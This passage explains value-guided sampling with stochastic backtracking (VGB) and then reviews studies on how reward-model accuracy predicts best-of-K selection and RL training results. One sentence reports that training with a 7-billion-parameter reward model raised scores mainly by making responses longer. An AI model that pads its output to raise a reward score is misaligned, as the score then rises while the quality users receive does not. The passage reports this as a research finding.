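A late score can still show that the previous token was a mistake. Ordinary generation can't use this information because it never deletes a token. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), which treats generation as a random walk that can add a token or delete the last one.

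At each step, the walk stays where it is with probability 0.5. Otherwise it chooses between the possible next tokens and a step back, with these weights:

- Each next token $z$ has the weight $p(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\,\hat V(x, y_{\le t}, z)$, where $\hat V$ is the scorer's estimate. This is the usual token-by-token rule.
- The step back has the weight $\hat V(x, y_{\le t})$, the score of the current prefix.

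For pass-or-fail tasks, $\hat V$ is the estimated chance of success. For other rewards, it estimates $e^{Q_\beta/\beta}$, where $Q_\beta$ is the soft value.

Suppose the current prefix has a score of 0.5. One possible next token has probability 0.6 and leads to a score of 0.7, and the other has probability 0.4 and leads to a score of 0.2. The forward weights are 0.42 and 0.08, which sum to 0.5, so the walk is equally likely to go forward or back. If both tokens instead led to a score of 0.1, the forward weights would sum to only 0.1. The prefix would look overrated, and the walk would step back with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

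These weights prevent errors from building up. The move between a prefix $v$ and the same prefix without its last token has weight $p(v)\,\hat V(v)$ in both directions. In the long run, the time the walk spends at any point is proportional to the sum of the weights of the moves available there. The only move from a complete response $y$ is back, so the walk visits $y$ in proportion to $p(y)\,\hat V(y)$. If the final scores are exact, complete responses therefore appear in the intended proportions, and errors in earlier scores affect only how long the walk takes.

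Rohatgi and colleagues prove a limit on that time, assuming that the final scores are exact and every earlier score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. The number of steps grows as

$$H^2\,(1+\varepsilon)^4 \log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

apart from smaller logarithmic factors, where $\delta$ is the permitted difference from the intended distribution. Scores that are wrong by up to a factor of 2 could thus require 16 times as many steps as perfect ones. Because the walk may stop at an unfinished response, the basic version can need about $H^3$ steps in total, though a small change brings this back to $H^2$. Ordinary generation needs only $H$ steps. Treating a block of text as one step would reduce the cost, since a response of four blocks has $H = 4$.

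With preference rewards, the reward model would provide the final score. VGB could then correct a prefix scorer's errors in approximating the reward model, but not the reward model's own mistakes.

The guarantee is weaker if scores are accurate only on average and the final scores are also estimates. The required number of steps then grows as $H^5$, and the proof shows only that VGB doesn't make typical good responses far too rare. A low mean squared error isn't enough even for that. In some cases, the logarithms of the scores have a small mean squared error, yet no method that relies on the scores alone can recover the intended distribution. This matters because developers usually train prefix scorers with squared error.

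Another way to keep errors from growing with length, even without backtracking, is to use scores that are consistent with each other, meaning they are the exact values for some reward, even if it is the wrong one. The log-ratio scores of implicit reward models are consistent by construction, but they may be harder to learn.

### Tests of backtracking

In the clearest test, a small language model completed strings of round and square brackets so that every bracket was properly closed. The researchers chose an opening that the model rarely completed correctly and trained a scorer on 10,000 of its completions. Each method then produced 3,000 completions:

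| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token steering | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 single tokens at each step | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 89.9% | 70 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB's outputs were highly accurate and varied, but it took 23 times as many steps as token-by-token steering. Always picking the best of 8 tokens used less computation and was slightly more accurate, so VGB's main advantage here is variety. The version with momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, needed only a fifth as many steps as plain VGB. In a further test, plain VGB matched the intended distribution better than token-by-token steering for all 12 openings, but the momentum version was no better overall than token-by-token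 steering.

On the string task with a, b and c, the researchers used scorers trained on samples instead of adding artificial error. VGB again came closer to the intended distribution, and its advantage grew with length. On the parity task, where a mistake affects the scores only after a segment is finished, VGB found successful responses faster than token-by-token steering once the scorer had learned to recognise failed segments.

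The evidence from ordinary text is more limited. When a model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from token-by-token steering. When a model wrote tests for a Python function, VGB came closer to the intended distribution of lengths, but not of data types. All these tasks have pass-or-fail outcomes, so VGB's value for preference rewards remains untested.

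### Accuracy as a predictor of results

More accurate reward models tend to be better at selecting responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models on picking the correct response out of four, then used each one to choose the best of 16 responses on seven other benchmarks. The models' average scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.87.

Accuracy was a much weaker predictor of training results. When the researchers trained a language model by PPO with 17 of the reward models, only the weakest stood out. Reward models with accuracy scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, provided they suited the language model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little because they were built from a different base model than the language model. *RewardBench 2* concludes that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

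One reason is that selection uses only the order of the scores, while training also depends on the distances between them. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-K, but can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives similar scores to the responses that the language model is likely to produce. They measured how spread out the scores were by their variance, after putting all reward models on a common scale. In one experiment, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations are rough because the experiment compared only a handful of reward models, including one built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

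Some errors in a reward model can even speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers an excellent response with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8 and many poor ones with −1. Training raises a response's score in the language model in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. If the mediocre response has a probability of 10% and the excellent one 0.1%, the push towards the mediocre response is about 90 times as strong. The language model can then get stuck on the mediocre response. A reward model that wrongly gives that response a low reward prevents this.

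The same researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in true reward was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They then stopped counting a ranking error if the wrongly preferred response still scored below the language model's average, since training would not reinforce it. This usually made accuracy a better predictor of the improvement, but the correlations stayed below 0.4.

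How well a reward model's accuracy predicts training results also depends on the test pairs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared two multilingual benchmarks on this, using 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in training results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%.

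A reward model can also rank a pair correctly for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning. Accuracy on the labels predicted training results only weakly, but a measure that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one dataset. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that higher accuracy on the original RewardBench did not always lead to better chat performance after training. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making responses longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

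Some of these findings apply less to prefix scorers, because the base model is frozen and can't get stuck on mediocre responses. A narrow spread of scores also matters less, though offsetting it with a larger $\lambda$ in token-by-token steering magnifies the scorer's errors. The closest parallel to blockwise selection is best-of-K, where accuracy was a good guide. But blockwise selection chooses several times between unfinished responses, rather than once between finished ones, and a scorer's accuracy on unfinished responses may be quite different.
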